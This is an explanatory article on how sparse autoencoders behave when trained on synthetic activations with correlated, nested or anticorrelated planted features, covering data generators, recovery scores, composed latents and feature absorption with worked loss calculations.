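# What sparse autoencoders learn when planted features are correlated

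## What are planted features, and how are they made to co-occur?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into separate parts that a person can name. Researchers can't easily check whether it has found the right parts, because nobody has a list of the parts a language model really uses. They therefore also test the method on artificial data, which they make by choosing the parts themselves and combining them into something that looks like a network's activity. They then train a sparse autoencoder on this data and compare what it learned with their own list. The simplest tests combine the parts at random, but in real text some parts appear together, some exclude each other and some are special cases of others. Sparse autoencoders tend to go wrong under these conditions.

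### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

For each piece of text that it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers, one list per layer. Researchers call such a list an activation and treat it as a point x in a space with d dimensions, where d is typically several hundred to several thousand. The usual working assumption is that the model represents each concept as a direction in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the assumption as a sum:

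x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present, or zero where it is absent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A network can still represent far more than d features by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one feature's presence slightly shifts the reading along another's direction. This does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely present together. *Feature Superposition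 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, two features that share a single dimension. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks) recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half the variance of each.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It has one hidden layer, usually with more units than x has dimensions, and researchers train it to reproduce x at its output:

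z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and b and c are learned biases. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and it fires on an input when its z is above zero. Its row of E and its entry in c determine which inputs it fires on and how strongly. Its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. The columns of D form the dictionary, the number of latents is the dictionary's width, and the average number of latents that fire on one input is L0. Many papers use "feature" for both the concept in the network and the hidden unit that should match it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "latent" for the unit, so they can ask whether it matches the concept.

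The standard training loss adds two costs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards x. The L1 penalty is the sum of latent activations, and λ sets its strength. The penalty depends only on z, so training must also hold every column of D at length 1. Otherwise, as Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by producing large outputs from small activations. Many recent designs drop the penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 directly. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others and the average L0 need not be a whole number.

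No version of this loss includes f. Training rewards an accurate, sparse reconstruction of x, and researchers can only hope that the reconstruction with the lowest loss is built from the network's own features.

### What an answer key adds

Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a language model's true features are unknown, so researchers grade autoencoders on stand-ins, such as how well a handful of latents can predict the language of a text or a person's profession. Planted features let researchers compare an autoencoder with the true features instead. A planted feature is a direction, with a known firing pattern, that the experimenter used to generate the data. The experimenter therefore knows the directions, which features fired on each input and how strongly, and the true L0. Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition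 with sparse autoencoders*, used planted features to show that an autoencoder trained with a plain L1 penalty could recover their directions.

Knowing the planted features also lets researchers test whether an autoencoder's errors come from training or from the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build the correct autoencoder by hand, using the planted directions as both decoder columns and encoder rows and setting all biases to zero, and then measure its loss. If its loss is lower than the trained autoencoder's, training failed to find a better solution that exists. If its loss is higher, the loss itself favours a wrong dictionary. This construction recovers exact feature strengths only when the planted directions are perpendicular, as they are in that experiment. For overlapping directions, Chanin uses an oracle that skips the encoder and returns the planted strengths.

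Results on planted data are limited evidence about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 planted features, a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to succeed when they may not be. This is a good argument if the planted data are no harder than real activations in other respects, but they concede that they do not know this. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the settings of any generator are partly guesses. Success on planted data is weaker evidence than failure, because a real network may have structure that no one thought to plant.

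### Adding up directions, or training a small network

The direct way to make test activations is to draw random directions and add them up according to the formula for x. In a few hundred dimensions, random directions are already close to perpendicular. Their typical overlap shrinks like 1/√d, and the *SynthSAEBench* generator can optionally reduce it further. Several toy experiments plant exactly perpendicular directions, which removes superposition, so any mixing in a trained latent must come from the way the features fire.

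The other way is to get the directions by training a network. Elhage and colleagues train a tiny network to compress a list of planted strengths a into x = Wa, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, and then reconstruct the strengths as ReLU(Wᵀx + bias). The columns of W are the features' directions, and x is the input a sparse autoencoder would later receive. Training adapts these directions to the way the features co-occur, so they are not random.

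Elhage and colleagues planted two kinds of dependence between features. In a correlated set, one random draw turns all the features on or off together, the way fur, ears and eyes would appear together in pictures of animals. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is on at a time. Where the trained network had room, it gave correlated features perpendicular directions, even while it let features from different sets overlap. With less room, it placed correlated features side by side, so that they added to each other's readings. Where it had capacity for only one of a pair, it kept the direction midway between them, (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and dropped the difference. In one experiment, the network had to fit three correlated pairs of features into two dimensions. When the features were very rare, they formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the features became more common, the partners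 in each pair moved closer together, until the network was in effect doing principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance.

Anticorrelated features tended to interfere with each other, and when they did, they tended to point in opposite directions. This adds almost no error, because the active feature produces a negative value for its opposite, which the ReLU sets to zero. Anders and colleagues found the same opposite pairs in a network with two hidden dimensions, although their features were far from sparse, each being active on half of all inputs.

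This means that the features in a trained network's hidden layer can differ from the ones that were planted. If the network has merged two features into one direction, no autoencoder can separate them, and a latent that mixes them describes the layer correctly but does not match the planted list. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) planted 256 features in correlated blocks and had a small network compress them into 64 dimensions. Before any sparse autoencoder was involved, the pattern of similarities between the network's own feature directions agreed with the planted pattern at only 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged over eight patterns. Adding up random directions avoids this ambiguity but is less realistic, because random directions carry no trace of co-occurrence and those of a trained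 network probably do.

### How strongly can two features correlate?

Take two features that each fire on 10% of inputs and fire together on 5%. If they were independent they would fire together on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they meet five times as often as chance predicts. The correlation between their on/off patterns is the excess over chance, divided by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09:

(0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.44

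If the two features never fire together, the same formula gives (0 − 0.01)/0.09, or about −0.11, the lowest correlation possible at these firing rates. For two features that both fire at a rate p of at most one half, the minimum is −p/(1 − p), which is −0.67 at a rate of 40% and −0.01 at a rate of 1%. Sparse features cannot be strongly anticorrelated, because both are absent from most inputs and shared absence counts as agreement.

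Rare features can be only weakly negatively correlated, so toy experiments on negative correlation use features that fire often. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let each of five features fire on 40% of inputs. A language model presumably has few features that common, so any single negative correlation in it is likely to be weak, although there may be very many of them.

Unequal firing rates also lower the maximum possible correlation between two features. If one feature fires on 1% of inputs, and only when another that fires on 10% is active, their correlation is just 0.30, though they could hardly be more strongly dependent at those rates. Comparing how often they fire together with how often they would by chance is often more informative. In this case, they fire together ten times as often as they would if they were independent.

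### The generators

Independent features are the baseline, and some tests use only those. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) plants between 3,072 and 12,288 features and picks the active ones independently, all with equal probability. The simplest way to correlate two features is to set two conditional probabilities. In *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), f₁ fires on 25% of inputs, and f₂ fires with one probability if f₁ is on and another if it is off. Four choices of these two probabilities give the four relationships in the table below, whose last two columns are calculated from the first two using the arithmetic above.

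| Relationship | Chance of f₂ when f₁ fires | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is silent | Joint firing relative to chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Positive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.11 |

"Nested" means the child feature fires only when its parent does. The positive and negative correlations are mild, so any failures in those cases do not require an extreme one.

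Anders and colleagues sort features into groups, such as colours and shapes, and exactly one feature from each group fires on every input. Their smallest version has two groups of two features, and each of the four combinations occurs on a quarter of inputs. Every feature therefore fires on half of all inputs, two features in the same group have a correlation of −1, and colours are independent of shapes. In another version, 75% of inputs contain a single feature and only 25% contain a pair. A given colour and shape then occur together on 6.25% of inputs, compared with 9.8% if they were independent, so their correlation is about −0.16.

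Trees extend the nested pair to many levels. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) starts from a root that is always on. Every other feature can fire only when its parent does, and then with a fixed probability, so its overall rate is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root. The *SynthSAEBench* generator instead draws all the features first, then switches off any child whose parent did not fire. It can also make siblings exclusive (an animal may be a dog or a bird but not both) by keeping one at random when several would fire. Switching features off lowers their rates, so the generator raises the draw probabilities in advance. A child that should fire on 2% of inputs, under a parent that fires on 10%, is drawn with probability 20%, and exclusive siblings need a further increase.

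In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) divide 512 features into 12 groups, pick one active group at random for each input, and draw three active features from it, favoring more common features. Their formulas imply three active features per input, but they report 36 and set the autoencoder's limit to 36, which matches drawing three features from every group. The two readings give opposite correlations between features in the same group. If a group has about 43 equally likely features, two of them occur together roughly eight times as often as by chance when one group is picked, but about a third less often than by chance when features are drawn from every group.

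For large numbers of features the usual tool is a set of correlated Gaussians, that is, random numbers from a bell curve. The *SynthSAEBench* version goes as follows:

1. Draw one Gaussian number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers.
2. Let a feature fire if its number passes a threshold that depends on its intended rate: 1.28 for a feature that should fire on 10% of inputs.
3. Draw the strength of each firing feature separately, from another Gaussian with negative values set to zero.
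4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add them up, plus a constant offset.

Thresholding makes the features' firing less correlated than the underlying Gaussian numbers. For the pair in the worked example to fire together on 5% of inputs, the underlying correlation must be about 0.74, which gives a correlation of 0.44 between their firings. An underlying correlation of −1 gives only −0.11. Sampling from a full correlation matrix for thousands of features would be slow, so the benchmark uses 25 shared random numbers to raise or lower many features at once. Conjecture's older generator turns each Gaussian number into a probability and then makes a separate random draw for each feature, which weakens the correlation further.

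Papers on "correlated features" may correlate only whether features fire together, or also how strong they are. In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, features share only the on/off draw, and their strengths are unrelated. Anders and colleagues set firing and strength separately. In one version, a colour and a shape always have the same strength, so every input is a blend in fixed proportions, and they grant that these blends arguably describe the data more naturally than the four planted features. Independent strengths instead spread the inputs out between the two directions, which leaves evidence that there are two. Trees can also tie strengths together. *SynthSAEBench* multiplies a child's strength by the parent's strength relative to its average, so "golden retriever" is strong when "dog" is. Kurochkin and colleagues tie both firing and strength by mixing the strengths through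 a matrix (the Cholesky factor of the covariance they want), which spreads one active source over several features of its block in fixed proportions.

### Scoring recovery

The oldest score in this line of work is mean maximum cosine similarity. It is the average, over all planted features, of the cosine of the angle between each feature and the decoder column closest to it in direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Conjecture introduced it because an autoencoder may learn the right directions in any order. Its weakness is that one latent can be the best match for several features, so a latent that blends them gets credit more than once.

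One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents with planted features so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible and no latent or feature appears in two pairs. The score is the average cosine similarity over the pairs. *SynthSAEBench* adds a uniqueness score, which is the number of different planted features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Other work, such as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), counts a planted feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest latent is above a threshold, in this case 0.8, with no one-to-one rule. Shi and colleagues warn that recovery percentages are not comparable across different scoring rules or data generators.

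A latent can have a high cosine with one feature and still mix in a good deal of another. A latent that points along f₁ plus a quarter of a perpendicular f₂ has a cosine of 0.97 with f₁. At the 0.8 threshold, f₂ can be present at up to three quarters of the strength of f₁ and the latent still counts as a recovery. An even blend of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which looks fairly high in an average. The right baseline is also above zero, because with 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the nearest one to any given feature has a cosine of about a third by chance.

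The matched average also leaves out features that have no latent, because it divides by the number of pairs. Chanin's oracle holds only 4,096 of the 16,384 planted directions but scores the maximum of 1.0. The *SynthSAEBench* score ignores the sign of the cosine, so a latent that points exactly away from a feature gets the maximum score. Kurochkin and colleagues object that matching pair by pair ignores groups, since a cluster of related planted features ought to correspond to a cluster of latents. They instead use a matching method that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once.

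The main thing cosine scores miss is whether a latent fires on the right inputs, because they depend only on the decoder. Chanin makes a deliberately broken control by shuffling the decoder columns among the latents. Each latent then adds the wrong direction, but the matched cosine is unchanged because the set of directions is the same. With nested features, ordinary training produces a milder version of this problem. Chanin and colleagues show a parent latent whose decoder direction is exactly right but which does not fire whenever the child feature is present.

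Whether a latent fires when its matched feature is present is scored separately, usually with F1. This combines precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present, with recall, the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fired. *Beyond SAEs* scores the strengths as well as the directions, and finds that the strengths improve when the dictionary stays fixed and an optimiser recomputes them for each input, so some of the error lies in the encoder. Chanin found that, on the same planted data, the L0 that gave the best directions was different from the L0 that gave the best firing.

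## Why would a sparsity penalty favour one latent for two features, and did the first test show it?

The L1 penalty is proportional to the total activation of the latents, whatever directions they represent. Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that training therefore favours composed latents, each of which represents several features that occur together. Three weeks later, four researchers reported that sparse autoencoders learned such latents on planted data. Readers then disputed whether the planted features were the right features to recover from that data, and most of the dispute depends on simple arithmetic.

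### A common pair and a rare third feature

Till imagines a layer with three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and, when they occur together, do so in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is rare. Ideally each feature gets its own latent, so an input that contains features 1 and 2 activates two latents. But training could instead produce one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together. An input with feature 1, feature 2 or both would then activate only one latent, which makes the sparsity penalty smaller. No latent would represent feature 3, so the autoencoder would reconstruct badly whenever it is present. Till claims that this arrangement still gives a lower total loss if feature 3 is rare enough and λ is high enough.

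Such a dictionary would mislead its users in two ways. No latent represents feature 3, even as part of a mixture. The joint latent would also probably look fine to anyone reading the texts on which it fires, because a combination such as "the word 'the' in a mathematical text" is easy to describe as if it were a single feature.

The saving also depends on the encoder. An ordinary latent for feature 1 would still fire on the joint inputs, next to the joint latent, and then nothing is saved. Each single-feature latent therefore needs a negative encoder weight on the other feature. One reader of Till's post doubted that suitable weights and biases existed, and another wrote them out. If a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two features, each either 0 or 1, the encoder is:

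latent 1 = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

latent 2 = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

joint latent = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

Exactly one of these latents fires on each of the three possible inputs. This works because the strengths are fixed. If they vary, the penalty is lowest when the joint latent represents the part that the two features share, which is the smaller of the two strengths. A single ReLU unit cannot compute the smaller of two numbers, so a standard encoder can achieve only part of the reduction in the penalty.

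### What a pair costs

When two perpendicular features f₁ and f₂, each of length 1, both fire at strength 1, the input is f₁ + f₂, which has length √2. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reproduces this input exactly with two activations of 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a joint latent in the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 also reproduces it exactly, but with one activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 0.59λ to 1.41λ. No other dictionary could reproduce the input exactly with a smaller penalty, because when decoder columns have length 1, the total activation can never be less than the length of the reconstruction.

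So if a latent is left over once f₁ and f₂ each have one, using it for the pair lowers the loss at any λ above zero, provided that the two features ever fire together. This holds even for independent features. If each fires on 10% of inputs, they fire together on 1%, and the joint latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ on each of those inputs. Correlation changes the total reduction, which is five times as large if the same two features fire together on 5% of inputs. When there are many pairs and only a few spare latents, using those latents for the pairs that fire together most often lowers the loss the most.

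A control run in *A is for Absorption* (2024) fits this picture. Its four planted features fire independently at strength 1, one on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and the autoencoder has four latents. Trained with an L1 penalty on 100 million activations, it learned one latent for each feature. It had no spare latent, so using one for a pair of features would have meant losing a feature. The arithmetic predicts that this one-to-one match will fail once there are five or more latents.

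### What a composed latent costs when none is spare

With the width now fixed at two, the candidate dictionaries are {f₁, f₂} and {f₁, joint}. The table gives the loss of each dictionary on each kind of input. The loss is squared error plus λ times the L1 penalty, with λ = 0.1, and the activations are the non-negative values that minimise it.

| Input | Loss with {f₁, f₂} | Loss with {f₁, joint} |
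|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| f₂ alone | 0.098 | 0.568 |
| Both | 0.195 | 0.139 |

The first entry is slightly below λ because the best activation is 0.95 rather than 1. Lowering the activation from 1 to 0.95 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The large number in the middle row comes from an input that the second dictionary cannot represent. The dictionary's only useful latent points 45 degrees away from f₂, so even at the best activation, about half of the input's squared length remains as error.

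Replacing f₂ with the joint latent lowers the loss by 0.056 on each input with both features and raises it by 0.471 on each input with f₂ alone. The joint latent therefore gives a lower average loss only if inputs with f₂ alone are less than about 0.12 times as common as inputs with both, which means f₁ must be present at least 89% of the time that f₂ fires. How often f₁ fires alone makes no difference, since both dictionaries handle it equally well. Two features that each fire on 10% of inputs and occur together on 5% are far from this threshold, and the average loss of {f₁, joint} on them is about twice that of {f₁, f₂}. The threshold ratio is almost proportional to λ, at 0.012 for λ = 0.01 and 0.37 for λ = 0.3.

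This comparison of two candidates does not find the global optimum. Turning each latent slightly towards the other gives a lower loss than {f₁, f₂} on the same data. The reduction in loss on joint inputs grows in proportion to the angle, while the error on single inputs grows with its square, so a small enough turn always lowers the loss if the features ever fire together. For the pair that fires together on 5% of inputs, the best turn at λ = 0.1 is about 3 degrees, and it lowers the loss by only 1%. For independent features that each fire on 10% of inputs, the best turn is a third of a degree. Few recovery scores would detect a turn of either size.

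Till's example also requires comparing {f₁, f₂, f₃} with {f₁, f₂, joint}, where f₃ is perpendicular to the others. At λ = 0.1, leaving out f₃ adds 0.90 to the loss on every input that contains it, so the joint latent gives the lower loss once the common pair occurs more than 16 times as often as f₃. This threshold is about 170 times at λ = 0.01 and just under 5 times at λ = 0.3. Till gives no numbers, but these thresholds make the worry reasonable for language models, where some features are presumably thousands of times rarer than the most common pairs.

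Till considers two fixes and doubts both. Lowering λ weakens the reward for composed latents, but also the pressure for sparse solutions in general, and Till sees no reason to expect a value that gets both right. Adding latents would make room for feature 3, at least while features 1 and 2 keep fixed proportions. If the proportions vary, the new latents can become further blends of the same pair. The arithmetic supports this, but the gains shrink quickly. Suppose f₁ fires at strength 1 and f₂ at 0.5. The sparsity penalty is 1.5λ with separate latents, 1.21λ with the existing even blend and f₁'s latent, and 1.12λ with a new latent made for exactly that proportion. At λ = 0.1, the new latent reduces the loss more than a latent for feature 3 would only if such inputs outnumber feature 3's by about a hundred to one.

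For evidence from a real model, Till turned to feature splitting, which Anthropic had reported in its early work on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in mathematics, especially complex analysis, and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic hypothesised that the model has many fine-grained features and that a narrow autoencoder summarises them. Till proposed that the model has separate features for the word, for mathematical prose and for topology, and that a wider autoencoder has room for rarer combinations of them. Both accounts predict clusters of latents with similar directions. A reader reported below the post that the decoder columns of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, lie much closer to their nearest neighbours than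 random directions do, but either account could explain this too. Nobody can tell a blend from a fine-grained feature without knowing the model's features, so the argument moved to planted data.

### Colours and shapes in two dimensions

One reader replied to Till with a small toy run on perpendicular features in which the autoencoder learned none of them. The first full write-up of such a test was *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Its main experiments used two colours and two shapes, with one of each in every input. A small network stored these four features in two dimensions, with the colours pointing left and right and the shapes pointing up and down. The autoencoder received the two-dimensional activations.

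Anders and colleagues trained with five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five values of λ, from 0.01 to 1. Each run lasted 125,000 batches of 1,024 inputs. They divided the squared error by the squared length of the input.

In the first dataset the colour and the shape always have the same strength. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.3, all five repeated runs learned mainly composed directions, and only one found any planted feature. Other settings did not reliably help. In the second dataset the two strengths are independent. Almost every run learned all four colour-shape combinations, more cleanly than in the first dataset, although Anders and colleagues had expected composed latents to be less common because the inputs are no longer blends in fixed proportions. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found planted features, but other runs at the same settings found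 composed ones and reached a lower loss.

The penalties help explain the second result. If the planted directions form a perfect cross, a dictionary of the four planted features and a dictionary of the four diagonals both reconstruct every input exactly, and both need four latents. They differ only in total activation. For an input with strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b for the planted dictionary and √2 times the larger strength for the diagonal one. The table gives the average penalties when strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

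| Dataset | Planted features | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% single features, otherwise independent pairs | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 75% single features, otherwise independent pairs | 0.63 | 0.77 |

On the first two datasets, the diagonals have a lower loss than the planted features at any λ that keeps the reconstruction close to exact. With independent strengths the advantage is only 6%, but that was enough for training to find the diagonals almost every time. The runs that found planted features had a higher loss, as expected from the table. The second dataset therefore supports Till's mechanism, because the planted solution was available at the same width and with the same accuracy, and the L1 penalty favoured the diagonals.

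This design, however, makes it unusually easy for the penalty to favour composed latents. Two groups of two give four features and four combinations, so a composed dictionary needs no extra latents, which is why Anders and colleagues call the case "really special". Two groups of ten would give 20 features and 100 combinations, and each combination would be much rarer than the features in it. They expect an autoencoder to recover the planted features there, but wonder about exceptions such as one colour that almost always comes with one shape. Till's example does not depend on having equal numbers of features and combinations, but it does involve losing a feature. Here the autoencoder lost none, since its latents covered the whole plane, though at the wrong angle.

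### Whether the planted answer was the right one

Ali Shehper argued in the comments on the post that the autoencoder had succeeded. Two perpendicular features span a plane, which contains infinitely many other pairs of perpendicular directions. The experimenters chose one pair to generate the data, but the autoencoder is trained only on the resulting points. It learned two opposite pairs of directions, as many as were planted. Shehper thought that no extra term in the loss could make it recover the experimenters' pair, because another choice of directions could have produced the same data.

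A second commenter, Lawrence, went further and argued that the data favour the diagonals. When a colour and a shape always have equal strength, every input lies on a diagonal of the cross and none lies on a planted direction. Lawrence also gave the L1 argument, that composed latents represent these inputs with activations smaller by a factor of √2. Lawrence suggested that the second dataset has the same problem, since its points fill a square whose principal directions of variation are the diagonals.

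The objection is right about the first dataset, but its point about principal directions does not hold for the second. Points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, so an analysis of variance alone gives no preference to the diagonals (the same is true of the first dataset). The preference comes from the autoencoder's L1 penalty, which favours small total activations. Shehper's claim that the data contain no trace of the planted directions also fails for the second dataset. The two strengths are independent when measured along the planted directions, but along the diagonals a large value of one forces the other to be small. A method that looked for independent strengths could use this difference to find the planted directions.

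Anders, the first author, accepted Lawrence's analysis and conceded that the features in the first dataset were not the ones the post had claimed, so the autoencoder there "isn't really learning 'composed features.'" Anders would have preferred to start with the second dataset, whose result was the surprising one at the time, and no longer thought that two groups with one active feature each were the best way to study the problem. In reply to Shehper, Anders agreed that the planted directions are easy to recover in this toy setting, because half the sum of two neighbouring diagonals gives a planted feature. But an autoencoder trained on a language model might learn separate latents for "the" in context A, in context B and in context C, and Anders did not know how to recover a general "the" feature from those.

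The single-feature variant addresses the objection that the autoencoder never sees the planted features, because half or three quarters of its inputs contain just one colour or one shape and so lie exactly on a planted direction. More of the lowest-loss runs found planted features, but many settings still ended with composed ones, and neither the learning rate nor λ showed a consistent trend. Anders and colleagues took this as a sign that the problem largely persists. In the table of penalties, however, the planted dictionary has a smaller total activation than the composed one once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature, and at 75% its advantage is 18%. If training still stops at the diagonals, the L1 penalty is probably not the cause, and it is more likely that the optimiser got stuck. The calculation leaves out dictionaries that mix planted directions with diagonals, and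 it assumes nearly exact reconstruction, which may not hold at the highest values of λ.

Till had noticed the same weakness in the first experiment. When all inputs lie on the diagonals, the dictionary with the lowest loss points exactly along them whatever the value of λ, yet very few of the settings came close to it. Training was failing to minimise the loss, which is a different problem from the one in Till's post, where the dictionary that minimises the loss is itself wrong. Till suspected that two dimensions leave so few parameters that runs get trapped in poor solutions. Anders was also surprised, and reported that in preliminary work larger dictionaries with more features seemed to get stuck less often. Logan Riggs, another commenter, pointed to Conjecture's earlier experiment, which had many more features and dimensions and recovered the planted directions at some settings. Anders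 replied that its scores were averages over all features, which could hide a failure on a few strongly correlated ones.

### Is a composed latent an error?

Suppose that two features each fire on 10% of inputs and occur together on 5%, and that an autoencoder has one latent for f₁ alone, one for f₂ alone and one for the pair. Each planted feature has a decoder column that matches it perfectly, so a cosine score counts both as recovered. But the latents for f₁ and f₂ each fire on only half of the inputs where their feature is present. The joint latent therefore makes the other two unreliable, whether or not it counts as a feature itself. Someone who used the f₁ latent to monitor a model for f₁ would miss half of the cases unless they knew that the joint latent existed and what it contained.

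Combining features has a different drawback when someone wants to edit a model's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a book to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". They described each sentence by three features, the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two came first, and computed a direction for each value from labelled examples. They also built a composed version with only two active features per sentence, in which each name has one direction for first position and another for second. The composed version can reproduce the first dictionary's reconstructions exactly, by adding half of the position direction to each name, and in practice the two gave very similar reconstructions.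 The composed version is sparser but needs about twice as many directions. To change the order of the names without changing the names themselves, an editor has to replace two features instead of one. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order would be sparser still, but any edit would mean replacing the whole activation.

The autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained on this task split features as well as composing them. In one part of the model they split the order of the names, which has just two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on its own small set of sentences, and the sets had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting where activations come in equal numbers from two round clouds of points. There, an autoencoder with enough randomly placed latents reached a lower loss than the ideal one with a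 latent for each cloud, and an autoencoder that does so exists for any λ, even with unlimited data. They do not conclude that autoencoders with split latents have failed, because a concept that people find natural may have no place in the sparsest description of the model's activity. This is a fair point, but it means that a sparse description can differ from a list of the model's concepts, and most users of sparse autoencoders want the list.

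Later work has mostly agreed with Till in treating composed latents as a fault. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first and concluded that the first one's latents are not atomic. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a training penalty that makes latents harder to break down in this way, at the expense of a 9.3% higher reconstruction error. Till's remedy was to penalise overlapping decoder directions, but this did not help Anders and colleagues in two dimensions, where the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four planted features.

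Composing features lowers the loss whenever latents are left over, which is more likely in a wider autoencoder. In the limit, an autoencoder could give each data point its own latent. The loss would be excellent, but the dictionary would only repeat the data. Somewhere between that extreme and one latent per planted feature, composed latents stop being useful summaries, and the loss can't be used to find where.

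## What happens when one feature fires only alongside another?

If f₂ never fires without f₁, a latent for their joint direction can replace the latent for f₂ with no loss of accuracy. A joint latent reconstructs badly when one of its features fires alone, but here only f₁ can do that, and f₁ can keep a latent of its own. Such pairs are presumably very common in language, since the word "short" always starts with S and a golden retriever is always a dog. *A is for Absorption* calls f₁ the parent and f₂ the child. It uses the term feature absorption for what sparse autoencoders do with such pairs, where the child's latent carries the parent's direction as well as its own and the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present.

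### The weights

Let f₁ be the parent and f₂ the child, perpendicular and of length 1, each firing at strength 1. Every input is then 0, f₁ or f₁ + f₂. Two autoencoders with two latents each, and with all biases at zero, reconstruct these inputs exactly:

| Weights | Planted solution | Absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent, encoder | f₁ | f₁ − f₂ |
| Parent's latent, decoder | f₁ | f₁ |
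| Child's latent, encoder | f₂ | √2 f₂ |
| Child's latent, decoder | f₂ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |

In the absorbed solution, the parent's encoder has gained a negative child component. When both features fire, the parent's latent computes 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire. The child's latent fires at √2 and adds √2 × (f₁ + f₂)/√2 = f₁ + f₂, which is the whole input. Its encoder does not need to detect the parent, because the child never occurs without it.

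Suppose that the parent fires alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Both solutions have zero squared error, so only the total activation separates them:

| Input | Share of inputs | Planted solution | Absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With strict nesting, the L1 penalty is 0.30λ for the planted solution and 0.27λ for the absorbed one, so the absorbed solution has the lower loss at any positive λ. Lowering λ shrinks this advantage but never reverses it. When f₂ sometimes fires alone, by contrast, the planted dictionary has a lower loss than the one with the joint latent if λ is small enough. Absorption needs no spare latent and drops no feature, unlike the composed latents in Till's example.

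Recovery scores based on decoder directions are misleading for both latents. The parent counts as recovered, although its latent does not fire on a fifth of the inputs where the parent fires. At a threshold of 0.8 the child counts as lost, although its latent fires on exactly the right inputs.

### Could some other pair of latents do better?

*A is for Absorption* proves its case with a family of autoencoders that runs from no absorption (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1). The parent's encoder is f₁ − δf₂ and the child's decoder is f₂ + δf₁, while the other two weight vectors stay at f₁ and f₂. Reconstruction is exact for every δ. When both features fire, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's has activation 1, so the average L1 cost is

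λ × [p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀]

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone. The cost falls steadily as δ rises, by λp₁₁ in total. Training therefore doesn't have to jump from one solution to the other, because even a slight amount of absorption lowers the loss.

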